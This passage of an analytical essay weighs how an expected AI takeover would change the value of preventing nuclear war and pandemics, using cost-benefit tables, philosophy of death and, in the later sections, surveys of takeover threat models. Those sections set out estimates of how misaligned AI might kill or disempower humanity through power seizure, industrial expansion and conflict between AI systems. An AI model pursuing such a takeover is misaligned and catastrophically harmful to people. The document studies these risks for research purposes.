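| Value of a 0.1-point cut in risk | T = 5 | T = 10 | No takeover |
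|---|---|---|---|
| VSL of $7 million, unadjusted | $646bn | $646bn | $646bn |
| VSL reduced in proportion to remaining years | $73bn | $146bn | $646bn |
| VSL reduced along the curve | $129bn | $215bn | $646bn |
| Life-years at $100,000 each | $47bn | $93bn | $412bn |

With a 0.1-point cut, the programme passes only if the takeover makes no difference to the VSL. With a 0.5-point cut, every figure is five times as high, and the programme passes on all four methods when T is 10. When T is 5, it passes if the adjusted VSL follows the curve ($643 billion) and fails if the VSL falls in proportion ($365 billion).

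Another reason to think a proportional cut goes too far is that a VSL compares survival with money, and a takeover makes money less useful too. People who knew that everyone would die in five years would have no reason to save for retirement, and might pay a lot to get through those five years safely. The same applies to the 7% discount rate, which partly reflects what the money could earn elsewhere, because an investment that matures after the takeover earns nothing for anybody.

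### Nuclear war and pandemics without the AI part

The programme includes measures against AI risk, and the 1.85% figure includes that risk. Spreading Toby Ord's estimates evenly over a century gives a risk per decade of about 1.05% for AI, 0.51% for full-scale nuclear war and 0.30% for engineered pandemics. AI accounts for more than half of the risk, while AI measures account for about 3% of the programme's cost. Shulman and Thornley don't say how much each part of the programme contributes to the assumed cut in risk. If misaligned AI takes over, however, the AI measures have failed to prevent it, so most of their share of the benefit should be left out of the calculation.

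The nuclear measures cost at most $10 billion. With T at 5 and life-years at $100,000, they pay for themselves if they lower the chance of a war that kills five billion people by about 0.02 percentage points over the decade, or roughly 4% of the nuclear risk. That is a modest requirement given how soon the takeover follows, but Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about what these measures would do, so even a 4% reduction is not certain.

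The same test gives a very different result for the pandemic measures, which cost about $300 billion. They would have to lower the risk by 0.64 points with T at 5, more than twice the entire 0.30% risk, and by 0.32 points with T at 10, still slightly more than all of it. Ord's figure covers only existential catastrophes, so the risk of a pandemic that kills five billion people is higher. Even if that risk is twice Ord's figure, the measures couldn't pay for themselves with T at 5 by preventing catastrophes of that size.

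This test, like the original analysis, counts only American lives. A case for the pandemic measures based only on American interests must include benefits other than preventing the largest pandemics.

### Benefits that come before the takeover

Preventing smaller pandemics would make up most of the shortfall. According to one estimate that Shulman and Thornley cite, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth up to $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion that the pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of 1%, so a 0.2-point reduction would mean preventing about one in five.

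Most of the $16 trillion doesn't depend on how long people would have lived afterwards. The estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, valued at $7 million each, or about $4.4 trillion in total. The other $11.6 trillion is mainly lost output and illness. Even if a later takeover meant that preventing the deaths had no value, cutting the annual risk of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $23 billion a year. To break even, the measures would need to prevent about one such pandemic in four instead of one in five.

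That slightly overstates what remains, because some of the illness and economic damage would have continued past the takeover. But more than 1.2 million Americans had died of COVID-19 by the time Shulman and Thornley wrote, almost twice the number in the estimate.

A takeover in the near future weakens the case for the pandemic measures mainly because they take time to start working, which leaves little time to use them. The monitoring network, for example, would cost $18.4 billion to set up before it detected anything. If the takeover is six years away and the measures work only for the last three, they would have to prevent about half of all COVID-sized pandemics in that time to justify six years of spending.

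A nuclear war would also harm its survivors in the years before a takeover, and a count of deaths omits that harm. Suppose the war kills five billion of eight billion people, and the other three billion live through famine and disorder that make their lives half as good. If the takeover comes five years later, the dead lose 25 billion life-years and the survivors lose the equivalent of another 7.5 billion, which adds 30% to the loss from deaths. Without a takeover, the dead might lose 40 years each, and the survivors might have ten bad years before conditions recover. The survivors' losses would then add only 7.5%. So an estimate that counts only deaths leaves out a larger share of the harm if a takeover is coming.

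The value of preventing a death also depends on how the person would have died. US and British government bodies have recommended a higher value of a statistical life for cancer deaths than for accidental deaths, since dying of cancer is usually worse. Shulman and Thornley suggest also using a higher value for deaths from nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. A later AI takeover would cancel the benefit of avoiding such a death only if it killed people in an equally terrible way.

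### Bed nets lose value too

Like vitamin programmes, bed nets save fewer years of life if a takeover is coming. Insecticide-treated nets that a charity hands out today protect children from malaria for about three years. A child whose life they save might live 60 more years without a takeover, but only about 13.5 if one comes 15 years from now.

| Cost per life-year, worldwide | No takeover | Takeover in 15 years |
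|---|---|---|
| Full programme, 0.5-point cut in risk | $400 | $3,200 |
| Nuclear measures, if they cut nuclear risk by a tenth | $100 | $780 |
| Bed nets | $100 | $440 |

The first two rows count everyone in the world. Both assume that a catastrophe at the end of the decade would kill five billion people who would otherwise live another 40 years, or five if the takeover comes. The $100 for bed nets is Thorstad's rough figure for the best global health programmes. None of the costs are discounted.

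The takeover makes a life-year from the full programme eight times as expensive. It also makes a life-year from bed nets more expensive, so the programme's cost relative to nets rises only from four times to about seven times. The relative cost rises because nets save lives sooner, when more years remain before the takeover. If both saved lives on the same date, the programme's relative cost would fall slightly, because the children saved by nets have more years to lose than the average person.

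Even if AI later takes over, the nuclear measures come close to bed nets in cost per life-year. This assumes that $10 billion would cut the risk of nuclear war by a tenth, which nobody has shown. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth, each life-year would cost ten times as much.

Other public spending would lose much more of its value. Many rules against air pollution and toxic chemicals prevent cancers that would appear decades later, and a takeover in 15 years would wipe out most of that benefit. The same is true of most spending on primary schools. Someone sure of a takeover would have good reason to favour work that helps people quickly, such as treating painful diseases or giving money to very poor families.

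### Forty years or 1,400

All these comparisons assume that people would otherwise live about as long as they do now. If AI goes well, they might live much longer. Bostrom considers this possibility in a paper about when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

He starts with an average of 40 remaining years per person, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that a successful superintelligence would find treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that rate stayed constant, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

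Launching superintelligence at once, as opposed to never, then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

In models like this, the value of the years before the launch hardly affects the best launch date. Bostrom calls it "relatively insignificant by comparison" with the 1,400 years of life that might follow. The best date depends mostly on whether people reach the launch alive and whether it goes well. If AI takes over, however, nobody gets those 1,400 years, and the few years before the takeover are all that anyone has left to lose.

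The possibility that AI could let people live another 1,400 years makes the takeover argument look stronger in one way, because a takeover in five years would reduce what someone gains by surviving a war from 1,400 years of life to five. But it also makes surviving a war more valuable to anyone who isn't sure that a takeover is coming. If there is a 90% chance that AI kills everyone in five years and a 10% chance that it lets people live another 1,400 years, someone who survives a war today can expect about 145 more years, compared with 40 if AI didn't exist.

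This result depends on giving a year of life in the distant future as much weight as one today. Bostrom also considers people who discount later years, with 3% a year as his middle case. At that rate, and with constant risks of death, the 1,400 years count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18. In the example, surviving the war is then worth about 7 discounted years. The prospect of advanced AI would raise the value of survival only if the chance of a deadly takeover were below roughly 44%, instead of 97%.

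Discounting also reduces the loss from the takeover itself. With discounting, the next five years count as 4.4 of the 18 years people could expect in a world without AI, or nearly a quarter. Without it, they are about an eighth of the total.

Bostrom adds that the period just before superintelligence might be more dangerous than today, since AI slightly weaker than superintelligence could help people make bioweapons or push rival countries towards war. Preventing wars and pandemics in that period would save more people, but each would gain less time if a takeover followed.

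### Objections to counting only people now alive

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view for this paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this choice reckless, particularly from a philosopher whose earlier work stressed how many people might live in the future. He worries that policymakers will read the paper as advice to hurry, and that Bostrom can always answer that he was only exploring one moral view.

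Haggstrom also argues that the model ignores what people want. Most would not accept a large chance of everyone being killed in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and many care about generations after their own. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, and he thinks it should first get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

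In the discussion attached to the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more complicated ethical view, but that he doesn't regard it as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He adds that analyzing the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who should make it.

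Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends the focus on the present. His main reason for speeding up AI development is the economic benefits and medical advances it could bring to billions of living people. He points out that in debates on other subjects, people almost never ask him to consider effects over billions of years.

Thornley himself rejects person-affecting views, and argues against every version of them in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024). On most such views, nobody is obliged to create a happy person. He argues that this leads to implausible verdicts when a choice affects both who is born and how well their lives go. His position is consistent with the cost-benefit analysis, which a government can use because its citizens care most about themselves and their families, whether or not they are right to.

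Haggstrom's point about consent doesn't apply to preventing nuclear war and pandemics, because prevention doesn't gamble with anybody's life for the sake of a longer one. His point about preferences does apply, because people who might die in a war want more than additional years. They want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. A takeover five years later would defeat both wishes, but a parent might still care a great deal about having those five years with a child.

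If the takeover kills everyone and the lives of AI systems don't count, the two moral views also nearly agree on the value of the remaining years. They differ because only the impersonal view counts children born before the takeover. About 130 million children are born each year. If we prevent a war that would have killed everyone, and the takeover comes five years later, those children live about 1.6 billion years in total, compared with 40 billion for the people already alive.

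## Whether dying shortly before everyone else is a small loss

Counting life-years assumes that a death is bad in proportion to the years of life it takes away. On this assumption, if a 30-year-old dies in a nuclear war five years before a takeover kills everyone, she loses five years. Her death is then an eighth as bad for her as it would be if she otherwise had 40 years to live. Many people find that hard to accept. Philosophers have debated similar cases for decades, usually ones in which a single victim faces two threats.

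### The deprivation account

The assumption comes from the deprivation account, the most widely held theory of why death is bad. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that if death is bad, it is bad only because life is good and death takes it away.

The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) is more exact. A person's lifetime welfare depends on everything good and bad for her in her whole life. A death is bad for her if it makes her lifetime welfare lower than it would otherwise have been:

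badness of a death = welfare of the life without that death − welfare of the life with it

In the entry's example, Hilda dies at 25 but would otherwise have had 25 more good years, followed by five years of suffering. The good years outweigh the bad ones, so her death is bad for her. If those 25 years would have been miserable, dying could have been good for her. The loss therefore depends on the quality of the years as well as their number, and the years before a takeover are worth less if people spend them hungry or afraid.

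The ancient philosopher Epicurus thought that death isn't bad for the person who dies, because only experiences can be good or bad for us and the dead have none. On this view, a coming takeover doesn't reduce the value of saving lives, because a painless death wouldn't be a loss even without the takeover.

McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, keeps most of the deprivation account but changes it in two ways. The first is that a person loses less by missing part of her future when her mind now is less closely connected, through memories, plans and character, to the mind she would have then. This helps explain why a newborn's death doesn't seem to be the worst, even though a newborn would lose the most years. *Severity and death*, an article on priorities in health care, expresses this loss as w × r, where w is the welfare lost and r is the strength of the connection.

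If future years count for less as a person's connection to her future self weakens, the next five years make up a larger share of her future's value. If the connection weakened by 2% a year (an invented rate), the next five years would be worth 17% as much as the next 40, instead of the 12.5% they would be worth if every year counted equally.

McMahan's other change is to count the loss of a given number of years as a smaller misfortune for someone who has already had a long and good life. This matters more than usual before a takeover, because nearly everyone has the same time left. A 20-year-old and a 70-year-old who die in the war both lose about five years, so without this change their deaths would be about equally bad.

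### A death that would have happened anyway

In McMahan's best-known example, a Russian soldier named Ivan shoots and kills a young cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade, a disastrous British attack in the Crimean War. If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer seconds later. The deprivation account seems to imply that Ivan's bullet deprived the officer of only a few seconds of life, and therefore that his death was hardly a misfortune. McMahan calls this the problem of overdetermination.

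McMahan answers that, in this case, the officer might have survived in many ways, and we more naturally imagine him riding to another part of the battlefield, out of range of both soldiers, than Ivan missing while Boris still fires. In an earlier article, *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), McMahan made this a rule. We judge how bad a death was by removing the whole chain of causes that led to it and asking how long the person would then have lived. Without the Crimean War, neither soldier would have threatened the officer, so by this rule he lost a long life.

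The rule doesn't help when the two threats are unrelated. In another of McMahan's cases, a 20-year-old steps in front of a bus and is killed instantly. An autopsy finds an aneurysm that would have killed him within a week. If we remove the causes of the accident, he still has the aneurysm, so the accident seems to have deprived him of only a week of life. McMahan imagines someone telling the man's mother to cheer up because her son would have died soon anyway.

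A war followed by a takeover is usually more like the bus and the aneurysm. A border conflict between nuclear powers has little to do with a flaw in how a company trained its AI, so without the war the takeover would still happen. But the causes can overlap. Suppose rivalry between two countries leads to a nuclear war and also makes both rush to build AI systems they can't control. Removing the rivalry removes both threats, so by the 1988 rule each victim of the war loses 40 years instead of five. It would be strange if how bad billions of deaths are depended on this. In the later book, McMahan says that a shared chain of causes is too minor a difference to make one death tragic and another nearly trivial.

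The philosopher Fred Feldman suggests that the real tragedy is that the officer died young, so we should compare his life with one in which he didn't. McMahan objects that this changes the question from how bad this particular death was to how bad it is to die young. The choice of "young" is also arbitrary, since we could equally compare the officer's life with one in which he reached old age, or lived as long as any human can.

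Hanser's *Where's the Harm in Dying?* (2005) summarises the solution McMahan finally reached. McMahan distinguishes a person's overall loss from the loss due to one death alone. The 20-year-old's overall loss is decades of life, and it is reasonable for his mother to grieve for all of it. But that loss comes from the accident and the aneurysm together, and the accident alone deprived him of a week. McMahan's solution therefore explains why the earlier death seems so bad without restoring its full badness, since most of the loss is due to the combination of causes.

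Applied to a war and a takeover, this gives an odd result. For the 30-year-old who dies in the war:

- preventing only the war gives her five more years;
- preventing only the takeover gives her nothing, because the war has already killed her;
- preventing both gives her 40 years.

So 35 of the 40 years depend on preventing both the war and the AI takeover. Crediting them all to AI safety would be a mistake, because anyone sure that the war was coming could dismiss AI safety on the same grounds, at least for the people the war would kill.

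The 1988 article also explains which comparison to use when deciding what to do. A man called Mort dies of cancer at 30. His death is a tragedy compared with a life without cancer, and that is the right comparison for judging how much to pity him. But doctors who could have stopped his final haemorrhage, but not cured the cancer, should have asked what his life would have been like afterwards, which might have been a few more days of pain. A government that can prevent a war but not a takeover is in the doctors' position. Preventing the war gives the people it saves five more years, even though it is tragic that they can't have more.

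### Harm and killing

Hanser doesn't accept that a second threat can make a death nearly harmless. He imagines that A murders B, whom hired killers would otherwise have murdered later the same day. Surely, he argues, A harms B just as badly as if there had been no hired killers.

He suggests that the harm of dying is the loss of a person's "vital powers", the basic capacities that all her other abilities depend on. Like losing one's sight, losing these powers is a harm in itself, whatever would have happened next. On this account, the 30-year-old killed in the war suffers about the same harm whether the takeover comes five years later or never.

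However, Hanser separates this harm from the benefit of being rescued. If one person would live 10 more years after a rescue and another would live 20, he thinks the second benefits more because she keeps her vital powers for longer. Preventing a war is a way of rescuing people, so someone can agree with Hanser that the harm is undiminished and still think that preventing it does less good when a takeover follows.

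McMahan replies in *On Harming and Killing* (2005) that we often can't decide how to act without asking what would happen otherwise. If a surgeon can remove a deadly brain tumour only by destroying the patient's sight, the blindness is a real harm. But the surgeon should still operate if the patient consents, because the patient would otherwise die.

The wrongness of killing better supports the view that the five-year gap shouldn't matter. Breaking both of someone's arms is worse than breaking a finger, but killing a 30-year-old doesn't seem worse than killing a 40-year-old, even though the younger victim typically loses more years. In *Death, Killing, and War*, McMahan attributes this to the killer's failure to respect the victim, whose worth as a person doesn't depend on how much life she has left. He admits that our intuitions may become less reliable when the victim is very close to death.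 Still, the law treats killing a permanently unconscious patient for an organ as murder, even if he would have died a day or two later.

Five years is much longer than that. So a leader who orders a nuclear attack on cities, or a terrorist who releases a virus, does about as great a wrong if the victims would soon have died in an AI takeover as if they wouldn't have.

The implications for prevention are less clear. A duty of respect mainly limits what people may do to each other. It gives governments a strong reason not to start a nuclear war, but it doesn't determine how much they should spend on stopping somebody else from starting one. It also has little bearing on natural pandemics, because nobody inflicts them on the victims.

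### People with little time left

Someone in their late eighties can expect to live about five more years, yet few people would call a massacre in a nursing home a minor crime or hesitate to evacuate the residents in a fire.

Official measures of health count years of life. Millum, a philosopher, notes that the comparison behind the deprivation account is built into QALYs and into disability-adjusted life-years, a related measure of the burden of disease. But applying the same idea openly to the value of lives has been controversial. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency published an analysis of air pollution policy that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. Critics called the reduction the "senior death discount", and in 2003 the agency said it would stop using such adjustments.

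When they can't save everyone, most people give some weight to how many years each person has left. In McMahan's 1988 article, Joe and Schmoe are both about to be hit by a bus, and a bystander can save only one of them. Joe has a disease that will kill him within two months, while Schmoe is healthy. McMahan thinks it is better to save Schmoe, who has more to lose. People who disagree usually appeal to fairness, since Joe has already had the bad luck to fall ill. *The badness of death and priorities in health* acknowledges that fairness might justify saving lives, but sets it aside to focus on how bad death is.

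Counting the years of life saved, rather than the number of lives, can seem unfair because it puts people with fewer years left behind people with more. This objection is weaker if an AI takeover will kill everyone in, say, five years, because counting years then puts almost nobody behind anyone else. Counting years would lower the value of saving anyone, including the people who decide how to spend the money.

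The dispute over older people is still useful evidence of how people value a short future. Even the agency's unpopular discount was proportionally much smaller than the difference in remaining years of life. A 75-year-old has perhaps a quarter or a third as long to live as a 40-year-old, but the analysis valued her life at nearly two-thirds of the younger person's.

### Whether the last years would be worth living as usual

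So far, each of the five years has counted as much as an ordinary year. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives a reason to doubt this. By "afterlife" he means that other people live on after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die.

Scheffler predicts that most people would feel "profound dismay", even though the asteroid would not shorten their own lives, and would lose interest in many of their projects. Projects that may not succeed for a long time are especially vulnerable, as are those whose value lies in helping many people over a long period. Cancer research is both, because a cure might never arrive and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly. He thinks the same applies to much political activism, building and environmental protection, but is less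 sure about art and scholarship. According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, he thinks even food, drink and sex might lose some of their value.

Part of the dismay would come from knowing that friends and children will die violently. Scheffler's second scenario removes this cause. He borrows it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, as the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* explains. Humanity becomes infertile, so there will be no more generations, but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects much the same loss of meaning and joy. This scenario is more useful for valuing the years before a takeover, because a count of life-years already includes the early deaths of friends and children. If Scheffler is right, the years before the end are also worse, and the count misses that loss.

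But his argument is about people who know what is coming. He says our *confidence* in humanity's survival helps other things matter to us, and people can have that confidence even when it is mistaken. If the takeover comes as a surprise, nobody feels dismay beforehand, and the last five years feel like any others.

If only experiences determine how well a life goes, a takeover that nobody foresees doesn't make the years before it worse. But McMahan's 1988 article describes a man whose life's work collapses while he is on holiday on a remote island, and who dies without hearing about it. Many people would still call the collapse a misfortune for him. Similarly, a scientist who spends her last five years before the takeover on a drug that needs ten more years of testing has wasted much of her effort, even if she enjoys every day.

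This reduces the value of preventing the war by less than it may seem. The takeover also ruins the scientist's work from before the war, but it does so whether or not she survives, so that loss doesn't count against saving her. Only her work in the extra five years matters, along with things that don't need a long future, such as time with her family.

Knowing about the takeover in advance would make people suffer more, but it could also help them waste less effort. A scientist who knew, for example, could stop developing the drug and treat patients instead.

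Scheffler admits that predictions like his are unreliable and impossible to verify, and other philosophers have questioned them. Harry Frankfurt replied that people care about many things for their own sake, including friendship and music, and would continue to. Susan Wolf thought that people might recover from their initial despair by caring for and comforting one another. She also argued that we already know humanity will end some day, and if that doesn't make our lives pointless now, it isn't obvious why an earlier end should. Another reply is that losing some worthwhile projects need not make a life worse, as long as enough others remain to fill it.

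These replies seem strongest for a period as short as five years. Most of what people do in five years has neither of the features that Scheffler thinks make a project vulnerable. And most people, however dismayed, would probably still try to save themselves from a danger such as a fire.

### What each view implies for a five-year gap

The table compares a death in the war, five years before a takeover, with an ordinary death that takes away 40 years of life. The last row shows the result if people know about the takeover and this makes their remaining years half as good. That assumption is probably too pessimistic.

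| View | How bad the death in the war is | How much good preventing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurus | no loss, as with any painless death | none |
| Deprivation account | 12.5% as bad | 12.5% as much |
| Deprivation account, with connections weakening by 2% a year | 17% | 17% |
| McMahan's overall loss | 100%, but shared with the takeover | 12.5% |
| Hanser's vital powers | about 100% | 12.5%, if the benefit is proportional to the delay |
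| Wrongness of killing | equally wrong, if someone killed her | no definite amount |
| Deprivation account, with years half as good | 6% | 6% |

The accounts based on overall loss and vital powers both imply that dying in the war is as bad as an ordinary death, but neither implies that preventing it is as valuable as preventing an ordinary death. Only the wrongness of killing might make prevention that valuable, and this reason applies better to deliberate attacks than to natural outbreaks.

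At 12.5%, a war that killed five billion people would be as great a loss to its victims as 625 million ordinary deaths, about eight times the death toll of the Second World War. At 6%, the loss would still be about four times that toll.

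## Takeovers that leave people alive

The 12.5% figure assumes that the takeover kills everyone. If the 30-year-old would survive it, preventing the war gives her the five years before the takeover plus whatever time she has afterwards, which could be decades.

It can be hard to find out how likely a takeover is to leave people alive, because forecasts often combine extinction with disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating a probability for one as a probability for the other. The number needed here is the chance that someone alive just before a takeover is still alive after it, and neither probability measures exactly that.

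An estimate of extinction risk doesn't show what share of AI takeovers would leave people alive. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Suppose the true figure is 10% and only a takeover could cause extinction. The chance of a takeover might then be 40%, with a quarter of takeovers killing everyone, or about 11%, with nine in ten killing everyone. Saving someone from a war shortly before a takeover is worth far more in the first case, because that person is more likely to survive the takeover.

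### How a takeover might kill people

The most detailed estimate of deaths is by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of the people now living to die. He puts the chance that the takeover causes human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. He describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic but sets out each step, so readers can replace the numbers they disagree with.

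He sees three main ways for a takeover to kill people:

- AI systems may kill people in order to seize power or keep it, and failed attempts along the way may kill many more.
- Once in power, they may expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for energy and materials.
- They may want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them.

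Industrial expansion contributes most to the chance of extinction. Greenblatt thinks an AI with no reason to spare people would kill them all this way, probably as a side effect. But sparing them would take very little of the AI's resources. Moving people into shelters might slow its expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies would move out of reach during the delay, but Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AI could eventually use. Keeping the Earth habitable would use more than building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use a trillionth.

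A very weak wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough. The AI might care about people a little, or somebody else, such as an alien civilisation it meets later, might reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants because each can predict the other's reasoning.

He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a weak motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that a weak motive isn't enough. It might not be enough if the AI is too impatient to accept any delay, if several AI systems are racing for resources and any that slowed down would lose a large share, or if the AI never gets round to such a minor goal. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70% that a weak motive exists and is enough.

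Greenblatt then adjusts this slightly. He gives a 30% chance of a strong motive (more than one part in a thousand), which would overcome many of the obstacles. Some AI systems might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Weak motives help much less against the other two dangers. An AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources for people won't accept a noticeably lower chance of winning a war for their sake.

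| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% of people die in expectation, including in extinction |
| Wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die in expectation |

The three extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die in a takeover is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

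Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, takes a similar view in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Christiano gives about a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions of people. He thinks the most likely reason humanity would die is that AI systems were fighting each other. Moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AI systems as a whole, but it could decide which of them gets most of the resources. He also worries about weak AI systems that can't be sure of winning unless they kill people, and about AI with particular plans for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre.

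Greenblatt and Christiano both say 50%, but Greenblatt's figure is the expected share of people who die, while Christiano's is the chance that billions do. If "billions" means at least two billion of the world's eight billion people, Christiano's figure is compatible with an expected death toll anywhere between about an eighth and five-eighths of humanity.

The estimates are also unstable. In the same discussion, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. After publishing his later notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%.

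### The case that almost nobody survives

Soares begins with an AI that doesn't care about people either way. It could burn the biosphere for energy, and if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to remove people, since a species that has built one superintelligence could build another to compete with it. In the discussion of Soares's post, Carl Shulman objects that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

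Greenblatt agrees that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone unless somebody gave it a reason not to. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI would care a little about people, and whether that would be enough for it to spare them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training produces minds with strange goals. A review in Lawfare describes the mind they expect as an alien one that "sees little use in keeping humans around". In the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they explain why they would expect a bad result even if an AI picked up a weak preference for "free people getting what they want".

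One reason is that an AI's other preferences would distort its weak preference for preserving humanity. People who want to preserve nature might still, if they could, remove parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise remove whatever it disliked about us. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the supplement, describes a hypothetical new breed of humans without music or loneliness.

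*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* argues that people as they are now would hardly ever be the best way to satisfy an AI's preferences. For example, an AI that values symmetry might rank human bodies highly and still find more symmetrical things to make. Soares makes the same point about trade. He argues that an AI that can rearrange atoms at will doesn't need human trading partners, because it can turn their atoms into better trading partners. Similarly, horses became much rarer after the invention of the car, and those that remain are mostly kept because some people like them.

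Finally, an AI could care about people in many ways they wouldn't welcome. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might copy their minds into a simulation, where the first few to master the controls would rule forever. Yudkowsky and Soares call the best version of this kind of survival a terrarium. They think even a happy terrarium is unlikely, and in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

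Much of this argument is about how well people would live after a takeover. A person held to the values of the 2020s would be alive and might live well by today's standards. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that as a terrible waste of what humanity could have become, but it could be an enormous gain for someone who would otherwise have died in a war.

Christiano also doubts that the target is as narrow as they think. People who try to help someone and see that the person hates the result usually try something else, and an AI with a weak wish to help could do the same. Soares answers that people might accept each small change and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. After a long exchange with Christiano, however, he came to think it somewhat more likely that AI would keep existing people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

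A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes gave at most a 10% to 15% chance that AI would care even a little, and based that chance mostly on possible trade with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, and keeping everything else about the same, lowers each person's chance of surviving the takeover from about 50% to about 9%.

### Whether caring a little means sharing a little

The two sides roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily pay.

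Christiano's reply to this kind of argument is that people do pay such amounts for things they hardly care about. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more on preserving the environment and respecting gods that most of their members don't believe in.

Greenblatt and his critics disagree about what it means to care a little. A company slightly attached to its first office might set aside a thousandth of its budget for the building every year, however rich it becomes. Or it might prefer to keep the building if all else is equal, but sell it as soon as the land would earn more as flats. Greenblatt expects AI to care about people in the first way, while his critics think the second is more natural for a powerful optimiser.

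The second kind of caring gives people much less protection, because a tiny share of the universe is still enormous. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. An AI that compares eight billion people with what it could do with four galaxies may well choose the galaxies. Greenblatt answers that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But humans are only one species, so it's hard to judge from them whether AI would share this reluctance.

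*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason for some optimism. AI systems learn from human writing, and most people would save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses from extinction if doing so were safe and took almost no resources. In a comment under Soares's post, another reader suggests that AI might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would leave existing people alone, even though it would have no wish to create new ones.

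### Surviving because AI still needs people

AI might also spare people out of self-interest. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers when a far stronger AI with no concern for people would still hold back. It starts with the easiest case, in which people can punish the AI, and then weakens humanity's position. First the AI is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what people produce, then it has no rivals, and finally it has no long-term stake in humanity. The paper concludes that misalignment and a huge difference in strength don't guarantee catastrophe.

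These reasons are strongest while people still produce something AI wants, and Soares's point about better trading partners suggests they would fade. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a related result with a model in which AI systems sometimes fail and people choose which to restore. AI systems in the model have a reason to treat people well, because doing so makes them more likely to be restored. This reason weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves, or become so numerous that people can help only a few. A person could therefore survive the takeover because AI still needed workers, and die ten years later when it no longer did.

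People could also lose control slowly, without any seizure of power. As AI does more of the work in companies, governments and culture, those institutions would depend less on ordinary people and have less reason to serve them. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It could happen even if each AI system does what its owner wants, so it needn't be a misaligned takeover in the strict sense. According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, people would probably not survive it for long. Even so, if people lost control five years after an averted war and lived another 20, each person saved would gain 25 years.

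### What survival adds to the value of prevention

Suppose someone would have died in a catastrophe T years before the takeover. If we prevent the catastrophe, she lives those T years. She then has a chance s of surviving the takeover and living another L years, each worth q times as much as an ordinary year. Her expected gain, measured in ordinary years, is

T + s·q·L

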